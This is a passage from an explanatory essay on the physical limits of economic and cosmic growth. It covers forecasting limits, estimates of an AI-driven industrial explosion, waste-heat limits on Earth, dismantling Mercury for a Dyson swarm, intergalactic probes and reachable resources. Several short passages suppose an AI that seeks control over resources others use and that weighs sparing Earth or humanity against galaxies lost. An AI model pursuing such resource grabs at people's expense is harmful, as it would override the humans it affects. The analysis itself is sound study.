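Each tenfold gain in precision adds the same 6.6 days, so measurements a million times better extend the forecast by only 40 days. The gains are probably smaller in the real atmosphere. Errors about single clouds grow much faster than errors about large storms and then spread to the storms, so the first few gains in precision help most. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this could set a limit on forecasts that no improvement in measurement would remove. Meteorologists usually put the limit at about two weeks.

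Forecasting averages is still possible. Anyone can predict that July in London will be warmer than January, even though nobody can tell whether it will rain there on a particular afternoon six months from now.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that something similar limits forecasts of elections and other political events. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better at these than trained teams of people with simple software, because such teams' error is already close to the minimum that the available data allow. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where nothing rewarded the best possible forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that modern forecasters rely on tools and training as well as biology. That answers the point about evolution but doesn't show that these teams are near the limit. Comparing them with AI on the same questions would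 test that claim.

An agent that can steer a system may not need to predict it. In the simplified atmosphere, an error grows by 41% a day. If the agent measured the temperature every day and cancelled 30% of any departure from its target, the departure would stop growing, since 1.41 × 0.7 is just under 1. The agent would never need a forecast more than a day ahead. It could also simplify the system, just as a grower who can't predict frost can build a greenhouse and control the temperature inside.

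Steering and simplifying both take energy, equipment and space, and they are much harder on a large scale. People can easily heat a greenhouse but not a continent. Steering and simplifying can also harm others, as when draining a marsh makes its water level very easy to predict but kills most of what lived there. An agent that dealt with uncertainty in these ways would have one more reason to want control over resources that others were using.

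### From directed workers to self-copying machines

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) accept that factories can't grow as fast as software can improve, but argue that factories could still grow extraordinarily fast, in three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers, perhaps through headsets that tell them what to do next. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. They multiply three gains:

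- The average worker becomes about twice as productive, because in studies of mostly manual jobs the very best workers produce 1.6 to 1.9 times the average.
- Better management makes firms about three times as productive, roughly the gap between average firms and very good ones.
- The number of manual workers doubles as people leave office jobs that AI has taken over.

One reader of *The industrial explosion* passed on David Manheim's objection that its estimate for workers assumes their productivity follows a bell curve. If the best workers are many times more productive than average, the gain could be much larger. But some of good workers' output may come from hands-on experience that a headset can't supply.

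In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar think that with today's physical technology such a system could double in about a year. Their first estimate uses figures for American manufacturers, which produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If everything they made were more equipment, the stock would double in about two years, and superhuman management might cut that to a year or less. Their second estimate compares the cost of a humanoid robot with a productive manual worker's earnings, which gives about five months. They lengthen this to between one and two years to correct for what the comparison leaves out, then shorten it to about a year because robots would be cheaper to build without human wages.

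They expect growth to speed up from there, since products usually get cheaper as industries make more of them. Based on past learning curves, they estimate that the growth rate would double for every one to five doublings in the number of robots. Fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots exist so far. Reaching the number that a twentieth of Earth's sunlight could power would take about thirty doublings, or thirty years at one doubling a year. If the growth rate doubled after every third doubling, it would take about six years. The six-year figure assumes that a learning curve would hold while production rose a billionfold. Transistors have kept getting cheaper over an even larger rise in production, but they are exceptional, and robots also need motors, joints and metal.

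The third stage relies on much smaller machines, because small things can take in materials faster for their size. Some bacteria copy themselves within hours. In good conditions, fruit flies, which have brains, double in days, and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that self-copying machines might eventually double in days or weeks, and they treat this as roughly the fastest possible. Another reader objected that evolution may not have found the fastest possible design, so the animals show only what can be done. That is a fair point, but the examples are also less encouraging than they look, because a fruit fly grows on sugars and proteins that other organisms have already made. A machine that had to build itself from rock would need the equivalent of mines, refineries and chip factories. Epoch AI calls the comparison weak evidence by itself.

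A later estimate for the second stage is more detailed.

*The AI industrial explosion part 1* (Damon Binder, 2026) uses official tables of what 398 sectors of the American economy buy from one another to estimate how fast the economy could grow if it put all its output into expanding itself. It assumes that robots or computers replace every worker and that all other technology stays the same. With factories running as hard as they could in a national emergency, the economy would double in under eleven months.

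This is much slower than it would be if only the robots had to double. Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot working almost continuously would pay for itself in about six weeks. But the mines, steelworks and power stations that supply it have to double too, and they take much longer to pay for themselves.

Waiting slows this kind of growth without stopping it. Suppose the economy would grow at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year if everything it built went to work at once. If each new machine or building instead sits idle for *L* years, the growth rate *g* satisfies

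*g* = 0.8 × e^(−*gL*)

With no delay, the economy doubles in just over ten months. A three-month delay raises the doubling time to twelve months, and a two-year delay raises it to twenty-two months. Binder expects average delays of two or three months if robots can build factories in three to six months. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

Binder also finds that poorer ores would barely matter, but that oil would be a constraint. Building enough equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil, and switching to solar or nuclear power would slow growth. If people consumed a moderate share of the output, the economy would double in around two years. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* shows that growth would start more slowly than that, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too little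 machinery and metal. Binder estimates that the transition would take several years.

Binder's results are more compatible with Jones and Tonetti's than they look, because both find explosive growth if machines can do everything. Binder writes that economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, which may be right but is a claim about technology. He doesn't think full automation is imminent. In AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, published in August 2026, he says current systems are not close to doing all the work people can do, and that his attempts to automate his own job failed.

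One commenter asked who would buy all the output, since nobody wants a new car every other day. Others answered that governments could spend without limit on an arms race or on remaking the world to suit an ideology. So the fastest growth may depend on someone having a goal that more resources always help them achieve.

Another commenter thought chip production would be the bottleneck. Binder doubted it, because chips are only a small part of the equipment the economy needs. But an input can be important even if it accounts for a small share of spending. In a weak-links economy, a shortage of a cheap input can limit the rest of production, even though unlimited amounts of it would add little to output.

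### Shortages of power and memory

AI companies have already run into shortages of this kind, long before reaching any physical limit on energy. According to the International Energy Agency, data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total. That is an average of 47 billion watts, about a quarter of 1% of human energy use and less than a millionth of the sunlight that strikes Earth. The agency expected data centres' electricity use to more than double by 2030.

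The difficulty is getting that electricity to a particular place by a particular date. A company can build a data centre in two or three years, but a new transmission line in a rich country takes four to eight. In 2025 the agency warned that strains on the grid could delay about a fifth of the data-centre capacity planned for 2030.

Supply has responded slowly, as prices show. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of thirteen American states, holds auctions in which power companies promise to have capacity available in a future year. The price rose from $29 per megawatt per day for 2024–25 to $333 for 2027–28, the most the rules allowed. Even at that price, the 2027–28 auction, held in December 2025, fell 6.6 gigawatts short of the reserve PJM wanted. Data centres caused much of the rise in demand, but households on the same grid help pay the higher prices.

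Memory chips show the competition between uses even more clearly. AI processors need a fast kind called high-bandwidth memory, which takes up about three times as much silicon per gigabyte as ordinary memory. An AI processor with 192 gigabytes of it therefore uses silicon that could have supplied 36 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. In December 2025 Micron, one of the three companies that make most of the world's memory, announced that it would stop selling Crucial memory to consumers so it could supply larger customers. The research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary memory would nearly double in the first three months of 2026.

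Memory makers could move existing production from laptops to AI within months, but adding production takes years. Micron's new factory in Idaho was not due to produce its first silicon wafers until mid-2027. In the meantime, more memory for AI meant less for everyone else. Some of the delay was deliberate, because memory makers have lost money in past gluts and are wary of building too much. These shortages show how fast supply responds when people run the companies and worry about profit, which may be a poor guide to an economy run by machines.

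Emergencies can speed up growth in production, though not enormously. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that the most comparable surges in demand made production grow 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast as before. Its examples include mobilisation for the Second World War and the demand for drones in Ukraine. It puts production in 2025 at about 16,000 humanoid robots, doubling every six months from a tiny base, and 570,000 robotic arms, doubling every eight years. With a similar surge, production of established types of robot might double every 10 to 16 months. These estimates, too, assume that ordinary people manage the factories.

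Scarcity also encourages people to use less. If Anyone Builds It's *But won't we run out of data* points out that a human runs on about 100 watts, so general intelligence doesn't inherently need a power station. It reports that leading AI hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year, and that from 2012 to 2023 the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If both trends held, the electricity needed for a fixed task would fall about fourfold a year, much faster than anyone can build power lines. So far, companies have used such savings to train larger models and serve more people, and their demand for electricity has kept rising.

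## How much Earth and the Sun can supply

Given a few years, companies can build more power lines and memory factories. But if energy use on Earth kept growing, it would eventually be limited by how fast the planet can get rid of the heat.

### Why heat sets a limit on Earth

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, including the energy that first moves a train or runs a computer. Earth can lose heat to space only by radiating it. An ideal radiator at temperature *T* gives off σ*T*⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10^−8. Averaged over its whole surface, Earth absorbs 239 watts of sunlight per square metre, and at its effective temperature of 255 kelvin it radiates the same amount. If industry adds *Q* watts per square metre, Earth warms until it radiates the extra heat as well:

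new temperature / old temperature = (1 + *Q*/239)^(1/4)

Suppose the added heat equals 1% of the absorbed sunlight, or about 2.4 watts per square metre. The fourth root of 1.01 is 1.0025, so the temperature rises by 0.25%. That is about 0.6 °C for an effective temperature of 255 kelvin, and 0.7 °C for the ground-level average of 288 kelvin. The actual warming would be greater, mainly because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat.

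Human energy use now comes to about 0.037 watts per square metre, so it would have to grow 64-fold to reach 2.4. The table shows how long this and larger increases would take, starting from 2025:

| Added heat (watts per square metre) | Warming at ground level, before feedbacks | Years at 1% growth | Years at 2.3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0.7 °C | 420 | 180 |
| 21 | 6 °C | 630 | 280 |
| 170 | 42 °C | 850 | 370 |
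| 430 | 85 °C (water boils) | 940 | 410 |

Growth of 2.3% a year means a tenfold rise every century. The physicist Tom Murphy uses this rate in an illustration described in UC San Diego Today, and finds that Earth would reach the boiling point of water in a little over 400 years. His earlier Do the Math post, *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), puts the average growth of American energy use since 1650 at 2.9% a year. World growth is now closer to the slower case. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) puts growth in 2025 at 1.3%, while the Energy Institute puts it at 1.7%. At those rates, the world would reach the first row of the table in 250 to 320 years.

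For now, greenhouse gases are a far bigger problem than the heat released directly by energy use. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts this direct heat at about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the gases people have added to the air. But ending carbon emissions would not remove the direct heat, which even a world running on fusion would produce. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) adds that better technology can't overcome this limit either. People could still get more out of each watt.

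### Why sunlight adds less heat than fusion

Fusion releases energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei, so all of it adds heat to the planet. Most of the sunlight that falls on a solar panel would have warmed Earth anyway, so the panel adds heat only by absorbing light that the surface or clouds would have reflected.

Of every 100 watts of sunlight, Earth reflects 30 on average and absorbs 70. A panel that reflects only 10 absorbs 90, so it adds 20 watts of heat. In Balbi and Lingam's formula, the added heat is

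*Q* = *P* × (*A* − *A*ₚ) / (1 − *A*ₚ)

where *P* is the power the panel absorbs, *A* is the share of light that Earth reflects and *A*ₚ is the share that the panel reflects. Here *Q* is 22% of *P*. A perfect panel would turn all 90 watts into electricity and so add only 0.22 joules of heat for each joule of electricity.

A real panel that makes 20 watts of electricity from the same 100 watts of sunlight adds much more heat, one joule per joule of electricity. A fusion plant that turned 40% of its heat into electricity would add 2.5 joules. Power beamed down from space would add one joule, because the sunlight used to make it would otherwise have missed Earth, plus a little more from losses in the receiver. Ground-based solar therefore has only a small advantage over beamed power with today's panels, but the advantage grows as panels improve. Panels over dark water add very little heat, because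 the water would have absorbed most of the light anyway.

Solar power on the ground is also limited. If perfect black panels covered the whole planet, they would collect about 340 watts per square metre and warm the ground by 27 °C. Fusion plants supplying the same power would warm it by about 70 °C.

### How long a growing civilisation could stay at home

The astrophysicists Balbi and Lingam ask how long the inhabitants of an Earth-like planet could keep increasing their energy use before making it uninhabitable. They assume that energy use grows by a fixed percentage every year from its level in 1800, and that practically all of it becomes heat. They take two thresholds from earlier research. A rapid warming of about 6 °C might cause ecosystems to collapse worldwide, and a warming of about 42 °C could lead to the gradual loss of the oceans. They find that at 1% growth, dangerous warming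 arrives within about a thousand years of the start of growth.

Cutting waste heat tenfold would delay each threshold by only about 230 years at 1% growth. The model probably underestimates the warming. When Balbi and Lingam tested it on a forecast for the United States and western Europe in 2100, it gave 0.36 °C of warming, while a detailed climate simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C.

Balbi and Lingam's second calculation deliberately leaves as much room for extra heat as possible by starting with a planet so far from its star that it is barely warm enough for liquid water. They report that even this planet would last less than a thousand years at 1% growth, and that its inhabitants could reach at most 0.85 to 0.9 on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the power they use. On the version they use, level 1 is 10^16 watts, each increase of 0.1 means ten times the power, and humanity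 is at about 0.73.

The ceiling of 0.9 looks like a mistake. It corresponds to only 2 watts per square metre, which would warm Earth by about 0.6 °C under the paper's own formula. Astronomers usually state the limits of the habitable zone as multiples of the sunlight Earth receives, and the figure would make sense if those multiples were never converted into watts. Converting them raises the ceiling to about 1.2 and extends the planet's time to about 1,400 years. The first calculation doesn't depend on this figure.

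The weakest assumption is that growth continues at the same rate for centuries after it has begun to do serious harm. Balbi and Lingam expect a civilisation to destroy itself, stop increasing its energy use, or move its industry into space. They also mention that it could block some sunlight to offset its waste heat. That would work, but offsetting each watt of heat would require blocking a watt of sunlight that crops or solar panels could have used.

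Growth could also end earlier. Haqq-Misra and colleagues (2024), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, discuss ten scenarios for the next thousand years, and Balbi and Lingam note that energy use has stopped growing in five of them. Only one scenario has a civilisation using more power than the sunlight striking Earth supplies. In it, artificial intelligences spread through the solar system, but they still use less than a billionth of the Sun's output.

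### Taking Mercury apart

Industry in space could use far more power without heating Earth. Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with collectors. A solid shell would be very hard to build and keep in place, so most designs are Dyson swarms, which consist of many separate collectors in orbit.

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out how people might build a Dyson sphere. Their collectors are lightweight mirrors that focus sunlight on heat engines or solar cells. A sphere at Mercury's average distance from the Sun has an area of 4.2 × 10^22 square metres. Half of Mercury's mass, made into mirrors covering that area, would provide 3.9 kilograms per square metre, enough for a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

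Taking the planet apart requires 1.8 × 10^30 joules just to overcome its gravity. The Sun emits that much in about 80 minutes, but the builders would begin with very little of it. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that:

- the first power source is one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury;
- a third of the sunlight that the collectors catch reaches the machines as useful power;
- a tenth of that power lifts material off the planet, while the rest goes on refining it or is lost;
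- half of the material is suitable for collectors;
- processing it and putting the finished collectors into orbit takes five years.

At Mercury's distance, a square kilometre receives about 9 billion watts of sunlight. A third of that power reaches the machines, and a tenth of what reaches them, or 300 million watts, lifts rock. Each kilogram needs 9 million joules to escape Mercury, so the machines launch about 34 kilograms a second. Half of this rock is usable, enough for about 4 square metres of new collector every second. In five years, one square kilometre of collectors can therefore lift the material for almost 700 more square kilometres.

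Those 700 square kilometres of collectors can then supply the energy to lift the material for nearly half a million. The complete swarm needs 4 × 10^16 square kilometres, which takes about six such steps. In Armstrong and Sandberg's simulation, Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass leaves in the last four years.

They say the details matter little as long as the feedback works, and this is roughly true of efficiency. If the collectors delivered a tenth as much power, each step would multiply the area by about 70, and the builders would need nine steps. The five-year processing delay matters more. If it were 20 years, the project would take about three times as long. With the one-year doubling time that some economists who study automation expect from robot factories, the project would take 55 years.

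The calculation depends on factories that can run on Mercury without people and make everything they need from its rock, including their own replacements. Nobody has built such a factory, but Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything nature can do and automate any task that someone can perform. They point to acorns, which grow into large solar-powered structures that make more acorns, and to NASA's 1980 design for a self-copying factory on the Moon.

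### Melting launchers and colliding mirrors

Heat is a problem on Mercury too. As the swarm grew, more of the Sun's power would go into the planet. The Quantum Milkman's blog post *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* calculates that if the Sun's whole output became heat there, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away. The most heat-resistant material it lists melts at around 4,000 kelvin.

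The launch machinery could therefore use only as much power as the surface could get rid of. If it released one joule of heat for every joule of lifting, removing the whole planet would take:

| Highest surface temperature | Time to remove Mercury |
|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 14,000 years |
| 2,000 K (rock and iron melt) | 850 years |
| 3,000 K (rock and iron boil) | 170 years |
| 4,000 K | 53 years |

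The Quantum Milkman acknowledges that one joule is a generous assumption. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, refining and losses use nine joules for every joule of lifting. If all of this happened on the surface, the work would take nine times longer, but the builders could avoid much of the heat by refining in orbit.

The builders could also take much less of the planet, which the blog post mentions as a possibility but doesn't settle. Armstrong and Sandberg think the mirrors would probably be films a thousandth of a millimetre thick, stretched between struts. The iron film for the whole swarm would weigh a thousandth as much as Mercury, and at 1,000 kelvin the builders could lift it in about 23 years. Struts and engines would add to that, and nobody has shown that such thin mirrors would hold their shape. The objection is therefore strong against removing all of Mercury in 31 years, but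 much weaker against building a swarm.

Other sites have different drawbacks. The asteroid belt has less than 1% of Mercury's mass, but that is still several times what the thin mirrors would need, and scattered asteroids shed heat easily. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) favors Mars because spacecraft can reach it and land on it more easily. By the paper's figures, a collector there would need 23 times the area of one at Mercury to gather the same power. The planets' average distances from the Sun give a ratio of about 15, which is still a large disadvantage.

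Once built, a swarm would need constant steering. *Ground to Dust* (2025) describes how the collectors in an abandoned swarm would start to collide at high speed. Each collision could produce hundreds of fragments, which would smash other collectors until only dust remained. If the collectors covered the whole sky around the Sun, one on a random path would typically hit another within about one orbit, or 88 days at Mercury's distance. *Dust to Dust* (2026) concludes that a full swarm with random orbits would destroy itself immediately.

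Careful design could reduce this danger. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026) finds arrangements in which the Sun's gravity and the pressure of its light keep reflectors stable without active control, and suggests stacking their orbits in parallel planes so that they cross less often. Armstrong and Sandberg expect the collectors to have plenty of energy for small corrections. They are probably right, but a swarm left without operators for a few months could be lost altogether.

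### Six hours of sunlight

Armstrong and Sandberg wanted the swarm to power the launch of von Neumann probes to other galaxies. They assume that each probe's replicator, the part that copies itself, would weigh 30 grams.

Giant electromagnetic guns or lasers would accelerate the probes, so the probes would need fuel only for stopping. They would still need a lot. A fusion rocket travelling at 80% of the speed of light must start with nearly 14 tonnes, mostly fuel, to stop 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg chose a launch speed for each kind of rocket and counted the galaxies a probe could reach before the expansion of space carried them away:

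| Rocket for stopping | Speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass | Galaxies targeted | Launch time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The launch times assume that the whole swarm powers the launchers. Only a third of the Sun's output becomes useful power, and the launchers waste half of that, so the six-hour case puts about one hour of the Sun's output into the probes. A group that controlled a thousandth of the swarm could launch the same probes in 250 days. Sending the probes to clusters of galaxies and spreading out from there could reduce the energy needed by a further factor of a hundred or a thousand.

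These times depend heavily on the replicator's assumed mass of 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg also consider a 500-tonne replicator, based on a cautious design from 1980. With it, the same launches would take between 900 and 11,000 years, which is still short compared with journeys of millions or billions of years.

The assumptions about the rockets are more delicate, because fuel requirements grow exponentially. The fission rocket has to extract 90% of the energy in its uranium, whereas current reactor designs could extract a little over half. If the rocket's overall efficiency fell by half, the launch mass would rise about 300-fold.

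Dust is another weak point. At 99% of the speed of light, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram would hit with the force of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about 31 probes must leave for one to reach the most distant galaxies, and they assume 40 to be safe. With ten times as much dangerous dust, the number needed would be roughly 31 to the tenth power, or about 700 trillion. They acknowledge that it would then be difficult even to get beyond our local group of galaxies without better shielding.

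### What the first builders would have to use

A complete swarm could draw on about two billion times the sunlight that reaches Earth, but the Sun could supply more. Over its lifetime the Sun will turn less than a thousandth of its mass into light, and Haqq-Misra and colleagues discuss ways to get more energy from a star's matter, such as letting it fall onto a white dwarf or black hole.

But whoever builds the first collectors will have to rely on the mines, factories and power stations within reach, which today are all on Earth. Companies are already planning to send more of Earth's materials into space. Elon Musk has talked about a million data-centre satellites, and Ars Technica's *SpaceX’s orbital data centers would create a new category of e-waste* (2026) calls this about the closest anyone has come to exporting valuable materials from Earth in quantity.

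How much a swarm would take from Earth depends on how much equipment it needs to get started. Armstrong and Sandberg's first square kilometre of collectors would deliver about 3 billion watts, as much as a few large power stations. At the density of their later collectors, it would weigh about 4,000 tonnes. If those first collectors and a modest factory could build the rest of the swarm from Mercury's rock, an AI could leave Earth alone and lose almost nothing. If the factory needed years of supplies from a huge industry on Earth, the heat limit would become important early. If energy use on Earth doubled every year, the added heat would reach 1% of absorbed sunlight in six years, and the oceans would boil in about fourteen.

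Staying below the 1% mark would still allow about 1.2 × 10^15 watts of added heat, which leaves room for a very large space programme. A tenth of that power could launch about 60 billion tonnes of material off Earth a year. An AI that wanted to keep Earth habitable could therefore probably do so without much delay to its space programme. The heat would not force it to keep Earth habitable, because many machines can work at temperatures that would kill people.

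## How much of the universe can be reached

A Dyson swarm could launch probes to other galaxies, but most of the galaxies astronomers can see are already too far away to visit. Even light leaving Earth today would never reach them, because the expansion of space is speeding up.

### Why light never arrives

Distant galaxies move away from us as the space between stretches, and a galaxy twice as far away recedes twice as fast. Gravity holds smaller collections of galaxies together against this stretching. The Milky Way is in one such collection, the Local Group, which has 55 galaxies. The expansion of space is accelerating, driven by dark energy. In the standard model of cosmology, dark energy is a cosmological constant, so its density stays the same as space expands. Under this model, distances between groups of galaxies will eventually double every 12 billion years.

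Because these distances keep changing, cosmologists measure them on a grid that expands with space. A galaxy stays at almost the same point on the grid, and its grid distance is simply how far away it is today. Light always travels at the same speed, but it crosses less of the grid each year as the squares get bigger. If *a*(*t*) is the size of the grid at time *t* compared with today, light that leaves now can cross at most

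*R* = ∫ *c* d*t* / *a*(*t*)

where the sum runs from today to the infinite future.

If distances were already doubling every 12 billion years, light leaving today would cross about 8.7 billion light years in the first 12 billion years, measured in today's distances. In each later period of 12 billion years it would cross half as much as in the one before, so it would never get beyond 17.3 billion light years. The actual expansion hasn't yet settled into this pattern, and Ord calculates a limit of 16.5 billion light years.

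The reachable universe is a sphere of that radius. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those in the observable universe, whose radius is 46.4 billion light years. We can see further than we can travel because light from the most distant regions set out when space was much smaller. Light that left our location at the Big Bang could eventually cross 62.9 billion light years of the grid. Anything that starts now, 13.8 billion years later, can reach only about 2% of the volume within that distance.

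Galaxies more than 14.4 billion light years away are receding from Earth faster than light, but light sent from Earth can still reach those less than 16.5 billion light years away. The distance between the light and such a galaxy grows at first. But the space between Earth and the light is also expanding, which carries the light away from Earth ever faster, so it eventually catches up.

Ord estimates that even the nearest other galaxy groups will be out of reach in about 150 billion years. Earlier studies put this at 100 or 175 billion years. The Local Group will then be the only source of matter and energy for anyone living in it, though its smallest stars will still have trillions of years left to burn.

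### What speed and delay cost

A probe that maintains a constant fraction *f* of the speed of light gets *f* times as far as light does, so it can reach *f*³ of the volume that light can. At half the speed of light, that is an eighth of the volume, or about 2 billion galaxies, and at a tenth it is a thousandth, or about 20 million.

The expansion of space slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies it passes, so to keep a constant speed the probe has to run its engines continuously or stop along the way and launch again. Coasting makes it easier to stop at the destination, but Ord warns that it can cut the distance a probe can reach by as much as half. This is probably one reason Armstrong and Sandberg's probes, launched at half the speed of light, could reach only 116 million galaxies.

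Starting late puts far less of the universe out of reach than travelling slowly does. The radius of the reachable universe is about 16.5 billion light years and shrinks by about one light year a year. Since volume depends on the cube of the radius, a year's delay loses roughly one part in 5 billion of the reachable volume. Ord estimates that waiting a million years would lose about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies. The loss grows roughly in proportion to the delay, up to about 20% after a billion years. After 10 billion years about 80% would be out of reach, and after 150 billion only the Local Group would still be reachable.

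The percentages are nearly the same for slower probes, because the smaller region they can reach shrinks in the same proportion.

Ord concludes that there is little reason to rush. A year's delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a successful launch by one part in 5 billion. If the year were spent making the probes faster, a speed gain of about one part in 16 billion would be enough, because the reachable volume rises with the cube of the speed.

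In absolute terms, three galaxies become unreachable every year, or thousands of stars every second. Bostrom stressed losses on this scale in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Counting losses in absolute terms doesn't conflict with counting them as a share of the total for someone who values galaxies in proportion to their number. If a year's delay for safety work raised the chance of success by one part in a billion, it would gain 20 galaxies on average and lose 3.

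The absolute numbers matter more to an agent that weighs galaxies against something of fixed value. Christiano guessed that sparing Earth might delay an AI's expansion by about a month. The AI would then lose a quarter of a galaxy, less than one part in 60 billion of what it could reach. An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources for people would accept that loss. But the AI in an earlier example would give up at most 8 million stars to save humanity. If it was losing 5,000 stars a second, it would wait less than half an hour.

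### How much of the matter is usable

Most of the matter in the reachable universe may not be usable. About 98% of it is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas spread so thinly between galaxies that it may never be worth collecting. The remaining 2% includes stars, planets and denser gas.

Like the Sun, other stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light. Matter that spirals into a black hole can release about 5.7% of its mass as light before it falls in, and in theory more if the black hole is spinning.

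Of every million kilograms of average matter, less than 10 kilograms will ever become starlight. If a civilisation could feed the usable 20,000 kilograms to black holes, it would get the equivalent of about 1,100 kilograms of light, over a hundred times as much. Nobody knows how to build a power station that works this way on a large scale. If it is possible, the starlight wasted before a civilisation arrives is only a small part of the energy it could get from a galaxy.

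Dark energy makes up about 69% of the energy in the reachable universe. Its density stays constant as space expands, so its total amount keeps growing. It would dwarf every other source if anyone could extract usable energy from it, but there is no known way to do that.

### Bringing energy back to one place

A civilisation could spread through the whole reachable universe if it used resources where it found them, but it could bring them home from only a small part of that region. Anything sent back from a distant colony, even a message, has to cross the same comoving distance (distance with the expansion of the universe factored out) as the probe that founded the colony. Even at the speed of light, a probe can therefore go only half of the 16.5 billion light years if anything is to return, which limits the civilisation to an eighth of the reachable volume.

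Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, works this out for slower travel. If colonists spread at a fraction *v* of the speed of light, the share of their final territory that can send at least one signal home is

1 / (1 + *v*)³

This share is an eighth at the speed of light and a half at 26% of that speed. We could exchange only a limited number of messages even with a nearby galaxy. For NGC 300, about 6 million light years away, the total is about 2,770.

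Bostrom claims that even an agent that cares only about its home planet would have reason to gather resources across the universe. Olson points out that colonies are useless to such an agent if they can never send anything back, so it should stop expanding at the distance beyond which nothing can be sent back. This would leave up to seven-eighths of the region it could reach for others. Agents that value what happens in the colonies themselves would have no reason to stop there.

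In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman (2004) calculate how much energy anyone could gather in one place. They imagine a shell of self-copying machines that spreads at almost the speed of light. The machines turn all the matter they meet into radiation, perhaps by making tiny black holes that evaporate at once, and beam it to the collection point. Sending radiation works better than sending matter because the expansion of space slows moving matter, so the machines would have to keep pushing it.

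To simplify the calculation, they assume that space is already expanding exponentially at a constant rate *H*. The greatest distance anything can reach is then *c*/*H*, called the horizon. If Ω_m is matter's share of all energy and *G* is the gravitational constant, the matter inside the horizon has energy

(4π/3) × (*c*/*H*)³ × Ω_m × 3*H*²*c*²/8π*G* = Ω_m *c*⁵ / 2*GH*

Only matter within half the horizon distance can be of any use, which leaves an eighth. The radiation also loses energy on the way home as space stretches its wavelength. If the machines find the matter at a fraction *x* of the horizon distance, the share of the energy that arrives is

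(1 − 2*x*) / (1 − *x*)

Two-thirds of the energy arrives from a quarter of the way to the horizon, and a third from two-fifths of the way. At the halfway point the share falls to zero. Krauss and Starkman find that these losses leave another eighth, so the final bound is one sixty-fourth of the original energy:

*E* = Ω_m *c*⁵ / 128*GH* ≈ 3.5 × 10^67 joules

That is the energy in the mass of about 2 × 10^20 Suns.

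The second factor of one eighth seems too low. Krauss and Starkman's formula reduces the density of matter as space expands but keeps the volume fixed, so matter disappears from the total. If the amount of matter in each expanding region stays constant, redshift alone leaves about 36% of the energy, and the bound becomes about one part in 22, or 10^68 joules. Krauss and Starkman also estimate that allowing for the slower start of the real expansion would roughly double their figure.

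These corrections are small compared with the uncertainty about how much energy machines could extract. The bound assumes that they can convert all matter, including dark matter, completely into energy. If they could use only 2% of the matter, and black holes released 5.7% of the energy in that 2%, the original figure would fall to about 4 × 10^64 joules.

Moving matter in bulk would be even harder. Ord suggests that a project needing everything in one place might do better to settle in a large cluster that gravity already holds together. The Virgo cluster has about 1,000 galaxies. About 2 billion galaxies are close enough for something to travel there and return, but much of their mass might have to be used as fuel for the trip.

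### Sharing with other civilisations

These totals assume that no other civilisation is expanding. A civilisation that set out today could reach Earth only if it were within 16.5 billion light years of us, but one up to 33 billion light years away could reach some of the galaxies that we could reach.

Olson thinks expanding civilisations are quite likely to run into each other, depending on how much one trusts arguments from humanity's place in cosmic history. Hanson and three co-authors made such an argument in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). Humanity seems to have appeared early, considering how long stars and planets will last. That would make sense if expanding civilisations will soon fill most of space, leaving few places where a species like ours could still arise. The argument is indirect, because nobody has seen such a civilisation, and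 it depends on humanity really being early.

The effect on our share would depend mainly on how far apart the civilisations began. Suppose they all start at the same time, spread at the same speed and stop where they meet. If their homes form a regular grid with a spacing of *L*, each gets a cube of volume *L*³:

| Distance between neighbours | Galaxies for each | Share of the reachable universe |
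|---|---|---|
| 10 billion light years | 930 million | 5% |
| 5 billion light years | 120 million | 0.7% |
| 1 billion light years | 930,000 | 0.005% |

A civilisation also loses more territory by delaying if it has rivals. If everyone travels at nearly the speed of light, a civilisation that starts a million years late loses half a million light years along each border. That is about 0.03% of its territory if neighbours are 10 billion light years apart, slightly more than the 0.02% it would lose without rivals, and 0.3% if they are a billion light years apart.

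Seeing no other civilisations in the sky is weak evidence against fast-moving rivals, since their light would arrive only shortly before they did. A civilisation spreading at half the speed of light would already be halfway to Earth when astronomers first saw it. Ord adds that a patient civilisation could hide completely by delaying visible activity in each galaxy until the light could no longer reveal it.

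### Whether dark energy is changing

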